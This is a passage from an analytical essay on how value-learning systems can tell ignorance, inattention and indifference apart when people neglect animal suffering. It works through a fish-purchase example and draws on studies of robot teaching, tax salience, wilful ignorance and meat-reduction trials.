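4. It fits one set of weights to all the demonstrations, on the assumption that the teacher neglected the feature in the first batch and attended to it in the second.

The comparison in step 2 matters because suffering can have a small spread even when the buyer is controlling only the price. At a surcharge of 2, a wholly indifferent buyer with β = 1 takes the standard fish 88% of the time, so the suffering varies little between purchases.

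In simulations, teachers gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two features, followed by up to five more. The robot generally recovered the true rewards faster than robots that asked about features at random, and nearly matched a robot that knew which features the teacher had ignored. It had less to gain when the neglected feature was height above the table, because movements that were good in other ways often happened to stay low.

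Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three conditions. The robot only asked for demonstrations, first showed how it would do the task, or named the feature it was unsure about. Naming the feature improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a normalized scale, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

Most of this difference came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers analyzed the same demonstrations without step 4's assumption about attention, naming the feature made the result worse by 0.017. When they applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. On average, people kept the arm about as far from the laptop as before. Naming the feature helped mainly by justifying the assumption that people were attending to it. A reminder at the fish counter could help in the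 same way. Taking the standard fish after a reminder is evidence of low concern, even though the purchase is the same as before.

The study also shows that people can interpret the same reminder differently. Some participants kept the arm as far away as possible when they heard that the robot was unsure about the distance to the laptop. Others demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than before. Similarly, a sign asking shoppers to think about how their fish died might lead some to buy stunned fish and others to buy wild fish because they assume it had a better death.

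The researchers told participants all four goals at the start and repeated them before each condition, because they wanted everyone to care about every feature. This isolated the effect of directing attention, but it meant that nobody in the study was indifferent to the laptop. The study therefore couldn't test whether the robot would recognize indifference, which limits what it shows about ignored suffering.

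The other limit is how the robot decides what to ask about. Features that nobody cares about also vary widely, and people would soon tire of questions about them. In simulations with an added apple, bowl, fork and marker, Merker and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, remove irrelevant features first. They told it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect that ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it if this was unclear. Such a filter would rightly drop the blue crate that the fish came in. But it could also drop the fish's suffering, since most shoppers buy fish without regard to it, and then the robot would never ask whether people care about that suffering.

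Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask people whether a feature matters. Asking would test for indifference directly, but only for features that passed the filter.

### Sales tax and drug plans

Economists have measured inattention in shops with a similar experiment. Price tags in most American stores leave out sales tax, which the cashier adds. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, added tags showing the full price to about 750 toiletries in a Californian supermarket for three weeks. If shoppers already took the tax into account, the new tags would give them no new information and sales would stay the same. If shoppers ignored it, the tags would have the effect of a 7.375% price rise and sales would fall by 11.7%, because sales of these products fell by about 1.59% for each 1% increase in price.

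Sales actually fell by 7.6%, relative to similar products and to other stores. The implied level of attention to the tax is

1 − 7.6 / (1.59 × 7.375) = 0.35

Shoppers normally responded to the tax as if it were about a third of its real size. This fraction is the equivalent of m for fish suffering.

To test for ignorance, Chetty and colleagues asked grocery shoppers which of eight products were taxed. The median shopper got seven right. Most people knew about the tax but didn't think about it while shopping.

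Hundreds of new tags might put people off buying, whatever is written on them, so Chetty and colleagues also compared two taxes on beer, using state records from 1970 to 2003. A 1% price increase from the tax included in the posted price reduced consumption by 0.87%, while the same increase from the tax added at the register reduced it by only 0.20%. The gap was still large when they measured changes over three years, so people can keep overlooking something for years.

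In the tax study, a dollar of tax costs a shopper as much as a dollar of price, so the response to prices shows how shoppers would respond to the tax if they were fully attentive to it. Fish suffering has no such benchmark, so the learner has to use behavior after the reminder and assume that the reminder produces full attention. If a reminder raises the inattentive buyer's m only from 0.1 to 0.2, sales of the stunned fish rise to 27%, and a learner that assumes full attention infers w = 1 instead of the true value of 5.

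Chetty and colleagues also explicitly assume that people choose what is best for them when the tax is clearly visible. Anyone who takes purchases made after a reminder to show what buyers really want from fish makes the same assumption.

In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) detect inattention without using a reminder. In their sample from Medicare Part D, which provides prescription drug insurance to older Americans, 93.7% of people stayed in the previous year's plan. Perhaps they liked it, found it hard to switch, or never looked at the others. People who compare all the plans should be as likely to switch when their own premium rises by $100 as when every other premium falls by $100. People who aren't looking won't notice the other plans getting cheaper, but a large enough increase in their own premium may prompt them to compare plans.

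People's decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of other plans. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove that, in several common models of attention, differences like this are enough to estimate how often people consider each option.

They tested the method in a laboratory, where people chose from ten goods but saw only some of them each time. The experimenters showed expensive goods more often. Under a standard model, which assumed that people always saw all ten, the frequent purchases of expensive goods implied that people hardly minded high prices, and the estimated effect of price was less than a third of the true value. The new method came close to the true value from the choices alone.

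This would help with buyers who pick up their usual fish without looking at anything else. It wouldn't help with the inattentive buyer in the example, who sees both fish and both prices and forgets only the suffering. Each of the three buyers responds in the same way whether the standard fish costs 1 unit more or the stunned fish costs 1 unit less, so the method would classify all three as fully attentive. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that anyone who considers a product sees all of its relevant features, but the inattentive buyer considers both fish and still forgets one feature.

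A third approach treats attention as a choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes people who decide how closely to look, which takes effort, and then choose the best option given what they saw. The learner first tests whether behavior fits this description. If it does, the learner estimates both the person's values and the effort attention takes, usually as a range of possibilities. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019) applies the idea to groups of YouTube users.

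In the fish example, this assumption counts against the inattentive reading. A buyer with w = 5 gains 3 units whenever remembering the fish changes their purchase. Someone who chooses their attention rationally would forget only if the downside of remembering outweighed the gain, and reading a label takes a second. The learner would have to infer that the buyer's w is below 5, or that thinking about the fish has some other downside. It may be unpleasant, which would also give people a reason to avoid finding out.

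### What people say about fish and insects

An experimenter can also ask people what they believe, as Chetty and colleagues did about tax. In June 2021, Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 people in the UK and weighted the answers to match the population. Its *Submission of Evidence to Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* reports two questions that correspond roughly to b and w. One asked whether an animal can feel pain, and the other asked whether we should consider its pain if it can.

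| Animal | Can feel pain | If so, we should consider it | If so, we should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 99% | 95% | 2% |
| Fish | 77% | 80% | 7% |
| Honey bees | 73% | 81% | 6% |
| Caterpillars | 58% | 53% | 16% |
| Flies | 54% | 42% | 35% |
| Ants | 51% | 49% | 28% |
| Mealworms | 44% | 44% | 31% |

The remaining respondents were neutral or didn't know. Few people reject concern for fish outright, but around three in ten or more say we shouldn't consider the pain of flies, ants or mealworms even if it is real. Doubt about pain can't explain those answers, so they are some of the most direct evidence of indifference. Bees and flies are both insects, but almost twice as many people would consider a bee's pain as a fly's.

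The questions are only rough measures of b and w. If 77% of people agree that fish feel pain, their credence isn't necessarily 0.77, since someone who thinks it only slightly more likely than not might also agree. The answers also depend on wording. Only 58% of the same people agreed that fish are sentient, although an animal that feels pain is sentient by most definitions. And because agreeing to take pain into consideration requires no sacrifice, a buyer who would pay half a unit to spare a fish could agree as readily as one who would pay 5.

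Other surveys also find widespread belief in fish pain. Compassion in World Farming's *Public attitudes towards aquatic animal welfare* (2024) reports that 71% of 9,197 people surveyed in nine EU countries agreed that fish feel pain. In Savanta's *EuroGroup for Animals / CiWF Fish Welfare Survey*, which also covered nine European countries, 13% agreed that fish don't feel pain. Animal-welfare groups commissioned both surveys. *Perception of Fish Sentience, Welfare and Humane Slaughter by Highly Educated Citizens* (Rucinque, Souza and Molento, 2017) reports that 80% of respondents in Bogotá and 72% in Curitiba considered fish sentient.

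If these answers reflect what people believe when they shop, doubt about fish pain explains only a little of the neglect. For a buyer with a credence of 0.8 and full attention, the sales figures in the example imply a w of about 0.6. Buyers must then care little, not think of the fish, or be wrong about something else.

They may well be wrong about how fish die. In the survey by Compassion in World Farming, only 39% knew that most farmed fish aren't stunned before slaughter, and 47% thought the word "sustainable" on a fish product meant that the fish had been killed quickly and painlessly. People with these beliefs see little reason to pay more for a stunned fish, even if they are sure that fish feel pain.

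The effect of informing people depends on which fact they learn. Suppose a buyer has w = 5, is 80% sure that fish feel pain, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the standard fish died without stunning. With full attention, this buyer chooses the stunned fish 40% of the time. Evidence that makes the buyer 90% sure that fish feel pain raises this to only 45%, but learning that the standard fish was not stunned raises it to 88%. An experimenter who told buyers only about pain would see little change and might wrongly conclude that buyers didn't care.

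People are less sure about insects. In Rethink Priorities' *US attitudes towards insects*, 52% to 65% of Americans said that honey bees, ants and termites can feel pain, but 24% to 45% answered "don't know" to questions about insect farming. *Identifying trends in reporting on the ethical treatment of insects in research* cites a lower figure for insects used as livestock feed, with 47% of American adults believing that they could feel pain and 19% uncertain. The 2022 paper *Edible Insects as Food* notes that few studies have directly asked consumers about insect welfare.

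### What happened when people were told

Telling people about insect welfare can change what they say they would support. In *Humane refinements improve public willingness to fund future research in entomology*, 1,361 adults in the US and UK read about five ways of studying insects, including live dissection and lethal collection. Some versions included a change that improved the insects' welfare, and others included a change unrelated to welfare. People were more willing to increase funding when the change improved welfare. For live dissection and lethal collection, the welfare change shifted responses from reduced to increased willingness to fund the research.

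Comparing these with neutral changes was a good precaution, because people might have been rewarding any sign of care by the scientists. The result suggests that many people give insect suffering some weight once someone describes it to them. But they were answering a questionnaire and gave up nothing, so the result doesn't show how much weight they give it.

Purchases are harder to change. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, had the option of watching a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers examined 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% for students who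 had studied meat and stayed at 52% for the others.

This is unusually good evidence because it comes from real purchases by people assigned to different lessons, but it doesn't show why the purchases changed. The lessons could have taught students about farms, reminded them of animals at lunch, or persuaded them to care more. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The average change in purchases also doesn't show which students changed. Every student might have cut back a little, or about one in seven meat buyers might have stopped while the rest bought as much as before.

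Reviews of experiments show that results depend heavily on what researchers measure. *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur et al., 2021) combined 100 studies, mostly of what people said they ate or intended to eat. People who received an appeal were on average 1.22 times as likely to report the desired outcome. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* (Green, Smith and Mathur, 2025) included only randomized trials that measured consumption at least a day after the intervention began. Across 41 studies and about 87,000 people, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations, which is very small. These trials also tested appeals to health and the environment, and changes to menus.

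Trials that aimed only to reduce red and processed meat had a larger average effect, 0.25 standard deviations. This could harm fish, since some people may replace beef with fish. A learner that observed only the increase in fish purchases might infer that these people now cared less about fish, when they were just trying to eat less beef.

Giving up meat is also a much bigger change than paying a little more for a stunned fish. People who would pay the surcharge may still eat meat after hearing the arguments against it, so small effects in these trials are weak evidence about what the fish buyer would do.

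### Unchanged purchases and changed values

If people buy the same things after receiving information about suffering, they may not care, or they may not have believed the information. If the evidence raises the ignorant buyer's credence only from 0.1 to 0.2, sales of the stunned fish rise from 18% to 27%, and a small study might not detect the change.

The stunned fish may also cost too much. At a surcharge of 8, even raising this buyer's credence to 0.9 increases the chance of choosing it from almost nothing to only 3%. Habit can hide a change of mind too. If 90% of shoppers buy whatever they bought last time without looking, information that convinces everyone will at first change the purchases of only the other 10%.

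Experimenters can check for some of this by asking people afterwards what they believe, testing whether they noticed the reminder, and removing the surcharge for a while. Suppose they find that buyers now put fish pain at 0.9, have it fully in mind and still take the stunned fish 18% of the time. Then w is about 0.56, and low concern is a much better explanation than before. An unchanged purchase supports indifference more strongly when experimenters have made more of these checks.

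A change in purchases is also ambiguous, because the information may have changed what people value. Suppose that footage of a slaughterhouse raises w from 0.5 to 5 in the buyer with little concern. That buyer now chooses the stunned fish 95% of the time, as the inattentive buyer does after a reminder. The two buyers' purchases are the same before and after, so an observer can't tell from them which buyer came to care more and which was reminded of an existing concern.

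Methods that vary the conditions of an experiment usually assume that values stay fixed. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), a learner chooses the conditions under which it observes an expert, so that each demonstration reveals as much as possible. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. But the expert has the same reward function under all conditions, and in the main results it acts optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. Assuming fixed values is reasonable when the learner varies the friction of an object on a table, but less safe when it varies what people have heard about animals, because that information could change what they value.

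Asking about beliefs at each step provides a partial test. If information affects purchases only through credence, the ignorant buyer should choose the stunned fish 18% of the time at a credence of 0.1, 27% at 0.2, 50% at 0.4 and 92% at 0.9. A faster rise would suggest that the information was also making buyers care more, or keeping the fish in mind. If purchases rose while beliefs stayed the same, ignorance couldn't be the explanation. Asking people beforehand whether fish pain should count if it is real would also help. If those who said yes were the ones who later changed what they bought, that would suggest they already cared.

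Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to all of these experiments, since what people buy after a leaflet or a reminder is still only behavior. The experiments separate the three readings only if we assume that some kinds of information don't change people's values. That assumption is easier to accept for a table of stunning times than for a video of fish gasping on a deck, but the video may be what changes people's purchases.

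## What does refusing to find out reveal?

In the experiments so far, researchers decided who would learn about the animals. Shoppers can usually decide for themselves, and some turn the information down even when it is free. Their choice is further evidence about their values, because a buyer who hardly cares about fish should respond differently to an offer of information than a buyer who doubts that fish suffer.

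### What an answer would be worth

Suppose someone could tell the buyer for certain whether fish feel pain. The answer is useful only if it might change the purchase. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the randomness in the Boltzmann rule, so buyers always take the fish they value more.

The buyer with w = 0.5 takes the standard fish whatever the answer, because sparing a fish is worth less to this buyer than the surcharge of 2. The answer is therefore worth 0. The buyer with w = 5 and b = 0.1 also takes the standard fish now, but would switch on learning that fish feel pain, and would gain 5 − 2 = 3 units by switching. This buyer thinks there is a one in ten chance of that answer, so hearing it is worth

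0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3

units per purchase, or 15 units over 50 shopping trips. The inattentive buyer is already certain that fish feel pain and has nothing to learn, though the offer might be a useful reminder.

For a fully attentive buyer with w = 5, the value of the answer depends on how unsure the buyer is and how close they are to switching.

| Credence that fish feel pain | Purchase without the answer | Value of the answer |
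|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Standard | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | Standard | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | Either | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | Stunned | 0.2 |
| 1 | Stunned | 0 |

In practice, nobody can say for certain whether fish feel pain. The doubtful buyer switches only above a credence of 0.4, so evidence that could raise it from 0.1 to at most 0.3 is worth nothing to that buyer. Facts that can be checked may be worth more. For example, the earlier buyer with w = 5 and b = 0.8 thought there was a 40% chance that the standard fish died without stunning. If it did, the stunned fish is 5 × 0.8 − 2 = 2 units better, so finding out is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

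The answer's value is never negative to a buyer who cares only about the price and the fish, because they can always ignore it, so such a buyer would not pay to stay ignorant. The buyer with little concern should be equally happy to hear the answer or not, and a penny either way should decide the choice. The doubtful buyer should accept a free answer and even pay a little for it.

### People who would rather not know

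Some people prefer not to know how farm animals are raised. Bell, Norwood and Lusk (2017), in *Are consumers wilfully ignorant about animal welfare?*, surveyed 1,000 people in Oklahoma about pig farming. Between 24% and 44% said they didn't want to know how farmers raise pigs, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents then chose between seeing a picture of how farms house pregnant sows and seeing a blank page. About a third chose the blank page, even when they had to look at it for 20 seconds.

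People who didn't care or who expected nothing bad could also have chosen the blank page, since it took no extra effort. Most of those who didn't want to know said they trusted farmers or had more important things to think about, and only about a third said knowing might make them feel guilty. But when Bell and colleagues asked the other respondents why some people don't want to know, guilt was the most common explanation. People may be more candid about others' motives than their own, or they may just be guessing.

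Bell and colleagues also cite a Dutch study by Onwezen and van der Weele, *When indifference is ambivalence* (2016), in which about 27% of people admitted to ignoring information about meat production while expressing concern about human responsibility. According to a summary in Faunalytics' *Meat Eating And Strategic Ignorance*, Onwezen and van der Weele argue that researchers often overestimate how many consumers are indifferent by counting people who care but choose to ignore the issue.

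A better test lets people choose whether to stay ignorant at different prices. Epperson (2021), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, reports an experiment, run with Andreas Gerster, on 330 students at two German universities. The students could watch a five-minute virtual-reality video about the life of pigs on intensive farms, or rewatch a video about the German central bank that they had seen minutes earlier. Both options took the same time, so refusing the pig video didn't let anyone leave early. The students chose between the videos at 11 different prices, and a computer then picked one price at random and showed them the video they had chosen at that price.

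| Terms for watching the pig video | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Receive €8 | 98% |
| Receive €0.50 | 86% |
| Free | 70% |
| Pay €0.50 | 35% |
| Pay €8 | 4% |

30% refused when the video was free, but about half of them would have watched it for 50 cents. These students may have had only a slight preference or none. The remaining 14% gave up at least 50 cents to avoid the video, which neither the buyer with little concern nor the doubtful buyer would do.

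Never looking something up is much weaker evidence than refusing to find out. Epperson values five minutes of a student's time at about €1, and only about a fifth of the students would have paid that much to watch. Someone who has never read about fish slaughter may just have preferred to spend the time on something else.

### Three reasons to pay for ignorance

To explain the 14%, a model needs another term. Let c be what a buyer would pay to avoid the experience of finding out, apart from any effect on purchases. For a buyer with b = 0.1 and w above 2, an answer about fish pain is then worth

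0.1 × (w − 2) − c

and for a buyer with a smaller w it is worth −c. Someone who would pay half a unit to avoid the answer might have w = 0.5 and c = 0.5, or w = 5 and c = 0.8. The refusal tells a learner that c is positive, but what it implies about w depends on where c comes from.

Refusing to find out may reflect hidden concern. A buyer with w = 5 may dread learning that the fish they have eaten for years suffered. In that case, c exists because w is high, so the refusal is evidence that the buyer cares.

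Another is self-image without concern. Suppose a buyer with w = 0.5 likes to feel like a decent person, and knowingly buying a fish that had suffered would feel as bad as losing 3 units. On learning that fish feel pain, this buyer would pay the surcharge to avoid that feeling. They would lose 2 units and gain only half a unit from sparing the fish, leaving them 1.5 units worse off than if they had never asked. At a credence of 0.1, staying ignorant is worth 0.15 units to them. They refuse the information because it would change what they buy, although they hardly care about the fish.

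The third is plain dislike of unpleasant material. Some people who have nothing against surgery still look away from footage of it, so their c is not evidence about w.

Avoidance can also produce inattention. Epperson notes that information may draw attention to an unpleasant belief, so a buyer who already thinks that fish suffer may avoid reminders to keep m low. This avoidance helps a learner somewhat in distinguishing suffering from the blue crate, which shoppers also ignore. Hardly anyone would give up 50 cents to avoid a video about crates. People who pay to avoid a video about animals must have some stake in what it shows, even if only their own comfort.

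### What happened when avoiders watched

Because the computer picked the price, some students who would have refused to watch the pig video for free had to watch it after agreeing to do so for money. All the students then chose a canteen voucher for a meal with or without meat. Watching the video reduced the share choosing meat by about 23 percentage points among students who would have refused to watch for free, and by about 7 points among the rest.

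Without the video, about 53% of the avoiders and 39% of the others would have chosen meat. With it, the figures were about 30% and 32%. The avoiders were therefore more likely to choose meat without the video, but after seeing the farms they chose much as the others did. We would expect this if the avoiders had hidden concern. The buyer with w = 0.5 and a self-image to protect would behave the same way, switching to stunned fish on learning the truth.

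The difference between the two groups is also uncertain. Once Epperson allowed for how often the students normally ate meat, a gap this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time, and the students' actual canteen purchases showed no clear difference. Epperson and Gerster's published version, *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* (2026), describes the avoiders as particularly responsive, but reports that their response vanished within two weeks. They may have had little lasting concern, or they may have managed to put the pigs out of mind again.

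In *Unpalatable truths* (Leach and colleagues, 2022), people in the UK and US who were more committed to eating meat closed internet pop-ups about the minds of food animals sooner than less committed people did. The two groups treated information about the minds of pets in largely the same way. Plain dislike of unpleasant material explains less of this evidence, because reading about a pig's intelligence is no more gruesome than reading about a dog's. The committed meat eaters probably disliked what the information implied about their meals, which would bother both a person who cared about pigs and a person who only wanted to feel decent.

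### Refusals in games about money

Most experiments on refusing to know involve money, which makes the motives easier to vary. The standard game comes from *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber. A player chooses between option A, which pays the player $6, and option B, which pays the player $5. One option also pays a second person $5 and the other pays that person $1, but the player can't tell which is which without clicking a button, which is free. Players were less generous when they could leave the consequences hidden.

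*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in games of this kind. When people could choose whether to get the information, 40% avoided it, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenters provided it. People who chose to find out were also 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received the information automatically, Medical Xpress (2023) reports. So people who seek information seem to be more generous already, just as the students who accepted the free pig video were already less inclined to choose meat.

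Some of these players might have wanted to look good to the experimenter. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this with a double-blind version, and players still avoided the information and behaved less fairly. But privacy from the experimenter doesn't stop people from worrying about how they look to themselves.

In *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, Exley and Kessler (2021) removed the chance to be selfish in a control condition by giving a third person the money that would have gone to the player. If people refuse information only to protect their self-image while keeping more money, refusals should disappear in this condition. But across four studies, they fell only from 62–72% to 41–55%. Exley and Kessler conclude that concern for image explains at most 19–34% of the refusals.

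Much of the rest seems to have been laziness, inattention or confusion. In another version, the player's own payment was the same whatever they chose, and 47% still didn't click. When Exley and Kessler made players say yes or no to the information before going on, only 25% refused it. A learner that inferred a guilty conscience whenever someone left information unread would therefore be wrong about many people. The pig experiment is less open to this problem, because the students had to choose one video or the other at every price.

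The control condition also doesn't separate self-image from real concern. A player who cares about the other person may avoid the information so as not to feel torn between that person's $5 and their own extra dollar. This conflict also disappears when the player has nothing to gain. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's moral wiggle room?* that researchers have inferred motives from these games without stating the theory precisely, and that they understand its core concepts differently.

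### Separating the motives at the fish counter

Varying several conditions for the same buyer would reveal more than any single refusal. *Wigglers and the Willing* does something similar with money. It has each person divide money between themselves and someone else, then between two other people, and then in a setting where they can plausibly deny responsibility. For fish, an experimenter could keep the choice private throughout and vary three things:

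- The information could be a plain sentence instead of footage.
- The offer could come when the buyer has no purchase left to make, for example because the shop is about to stop selling fish.
- The shop could act on the information without revealing it.

To see how the last would work, suppose a buyer is certain that fish feel pain and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the standard fish died without stunning. The shop offers to check, and to swap in a stunned fish if necessary, without telling the buyer what it found. Everyone who joins pays a flat 0.2 units per trip, a tenth of the surcharge. The swap is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to a buyer with w = 5, who should join, and 0.05 to a buyer with w = 0.5, who should decline. Neither has to learn whether the standard fish was stunned, so c doesn't affect the choice.

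| Reason for refusing footage | A plain sentence | No purchase left to make | Secret swap for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concern (w = 5) | Still refuses | Still refuses | Joins |
| Self-image without concern (w = 0.5) | Still refuses | Accepts | Declines |
| Plain dislike of footage | Accepts | Still refuses | Depends on w |

These predictions are for the simplest version of each motive. A buyer protecting their self-image might still refuse information after their last purchase, because it would make their earlier purchases look bad. They might also join the swap because declining feels selfish. Raising the flat charge would help with this, because the higher the charge, the more a buyer who cares only a little about the fish has to value the good feeling to stay in. None of the studies above included an offer like the swap, the part of the design that bears most directly on w.

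### From pigs to fish and insects

None of these researchers offered people information about how fish or insects die. The studies by Bell and colleagues and by Epperson were about pigs, and the games were about money. The closest evidence about fish comes from the canteens in Epperson's study, where the pig video reduced purchases of fish and other seafood by about as much as it reduced purchases of meat from land animals. The students may have generalized from pigs to fish, but someone put off pork might also have picked the vegetarian dish without thinking about fish.

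People also have no reason to avoid information unless they suspect it will be bad news. Most people know that a video about intensive pig farming will be unpleasant, and the students in Epperson's study expected the pigs' living conditions to be bad. Fewer suspect anything about fish, since most people in the Compassion in World Farming survey didn't know how farmed fish usually die. Many shoppers might accept an offer to learn how their trout died because they expect a reassuring answer.

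The motive may be even weaker when the animals are insects. The buyer with w = 0.5 and a self-image to protect would give up 0.15 units to avoid an answer at a credence of 0.1, but only 0.015 at a credence of 0.01. In *Unpalatable truths*, people more committed to eating meat responded much like other people to information about food animals that they had no reason to think intelligent. If shoppers see mealworms that way, they may be willing to watch a video about mealworm farming whether or not they would care about mealworms that could suffer.

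## When does not caring count as a mistake?

Some shoppers would watch a video of how fish die, believe all of it, think about it at the counter and still save the 2 units. In the fish example, such a buyer has b = 1, m = 1 and w = 0, and buys stunned fish only through noise (β = 0.75). Ignorance and inattention can't explain this neglect, so it must come from indifference. That indifference could reflect what the buyer values, or the buyer could be mistaken about what they value, and an assistant has to treat it as one or the other.

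We can't tell from purchases alone whether not caring is a mistake. We also need normative assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann describe as beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People often agree about each other's mistakes even though the impossibility theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

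People only partly share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. Even the order of survey questions affects what people say about their own values. So someone who calls the fish buyer's indifference a mistake also reveals something about their own culture and history.

### Four places to draw the line

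The narrowest view is that only false beliefs about facts are errors. A broader view adds inattention and weakness of will. A third adds failures to apply one's own values consistently, and a fourth adds any judgment that the person would give up after full information and reflection. The table shows what an assistant would buy on each view. It assumes that correcting an error always leaves the buyer with w = 5 and that the assistant is certain that fish feel pain.

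| Buyer | False beliefs only | Also inattention and weak will | Also inconsistency | Also what would not survive reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that fish feel pain | Stunned | Stunned | Stunned | Stunned |
| Forgets the fish | Standard | Stunned | Stunned | Stunned |
| Minds a dog's pain because it is pain, but not a fish's | Standard | Standard | Stunned | Stunned |
| Would come to care after reflection | Standard | Standard | Standard | Stunned |
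| Would stay indifferent after reflection | Standard | Standard | Standard | Standard |

Counting only false beliefs as errors keeps the assistant out of arguments about what matters. *Position* (2026) recommends something similar for AI in general, with fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and room beyond them for people's legitimate differences in values. But counting only false beliefs means treating a buyer who forgets about the fish's suffering like one who hardly cares about it. If forgetting isn't an error, the forgetful buyer's real weight on suffering is w·m = 0.5, and the assistant should buy the standard fish. Putting m in the planner, as the fish example has done so far, treats forgetting as an error, which is a normative assumption.

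Most people would probably accept that assumption, since shoppers who forget something they care about tend to be annoyed when they remember. Weakness of will is harder to judge. Suppose buying a stunned fish today leads the shop to restock with another in ten days. The buyer has w = 5 but discounts the future like the smoker in Evans and colleagues' paper, with k = 0.3 per day. At the counter, the benefit counts for 5/(1 + 0.3 × 10) = 1.25, which is less than the surcharge. A month in advance, the surcharge counts for only 0.2 and the benefit for 0.38. This buyer would place a standing order for stunned fish but, if free to choose on the day, would buy the cheaper fish.

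If weak will is an error, the standing order shows what the buyer values. One could also argue that the purchase at the counter is better evidence of those values, because promising to be good next month is easy. Regret over the purchase, like a smoker's regret over each cigarette, would favor the standing order. The buyer with w = 0 would neither place the standing order nor regret the purchase, so that buyer's behavior would show no sign of weak will.

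### What Alice's algorithm would settle

To apply either of these views, a learner has to know whether belief, attention or value explains the neglect. Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice, the poker player who calls either because she wants the money and trusts her cards, or because she wants Bob to win and trusts his confidence. They write out each version of Alice as a short program:

- **Money.** Estimate the chance of winning from the cards, and call if it is above one half.
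- **Love.** Estimate the chance of winning from Bob's behavior, and call if it is below one half.

Both programs call in this hand, but reading their code shows what each is for. Similarly, a program that looks up how much a fish suffered and multiplies the answer by zero differs from one that never looks it up, although both buy the same fish.

Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else, and the parts of a brain have no labels. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help somewhat, because they give some information about how the brain handles particular concepts. A scan might show whether a shopper at the counter thinks of the fish's pain.

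Letting Alice see Bob's cards would be an easier way to find out what she wants. If he has the four tens, she wants him to win if she still calls and wants the money if she folds. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could distinguish her motives, but they add that anyone who interprets another person's behavior is already making many normative assumptions. One is that seeing the cards doesn't change what Alice wants.

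The indifferent fish buyer knows that the fish suffered and acts as if it didn't matter. More evidence of the same kind would make a learner surer that w = 0, but it wouldn't show that the buyer is wrong to have that weight, just as Alice's program doesn't show that she is wrong to want Bob.

### From dogs to fish

Suppose the same buyer would pay 5 units to spare a dog a similar amount of pain. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a learner can infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behavior. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health and nearly everyone values their health.

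In de Font-Reaulx's proposal, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person would give to have o for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference the person believes o makes to something else they care about. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot. If she would pay 100 units to avoid flu and thinks the shot cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, the shot is worth 15 units to her, all of it through Impact. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner might conclude that Miriam just likes being vaccinated and learn nothing about how she feels about flu.

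For the fish buyer, the question is why sparing the dog is worth 5 units.

| Why the buyer would spare the dog | What sparing a fish should be worth | Worth the surcharge of 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Pain is bad (5 units) | 5 | Yes |
| Pain is bad (1 unit), fondness for dogs (4 units) | 1 | No |
| Fondness for dogs (5 units) | 0 | No |

The 5 units spent on the dog fit every row. Knowing, for example, whether the buyer would pay to spare a rat, or a dog they disliked, would help rule some rows out. De Font-Reaulx's argument therefore gives a learner a reason to infer why people care about dogs, but doesn't justify transferring the weight directly.

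He developed the method to predict how people would judge things they have had no chance to react to, such as the insects in animal feed, which most shoppers have never considered. The method is less suited to the indifferent fish buyer, who has considered the fish and shown a weight of zero. If it predicts a weight of 5 for this buyer, the learner may have misunderstood why the buyer cares about dogs, or the buyer may be failing to apply that reason to fish. The gap between the two weights counts as a mistake only if we assume a person's values should be consistent.

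The buyer may not be acting on principle. Soenke Ziesche's *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* calls people "biased and inconsistent" about animals because many of them have an interest in meat, leather and land. People who want to eat an animal have a motive to believe that its pain doesn't matter, but they may still sincerely believe it. Buyers who admit the inconsistency could also resolve it by caring less about dogs instead of more about the animals they eat.

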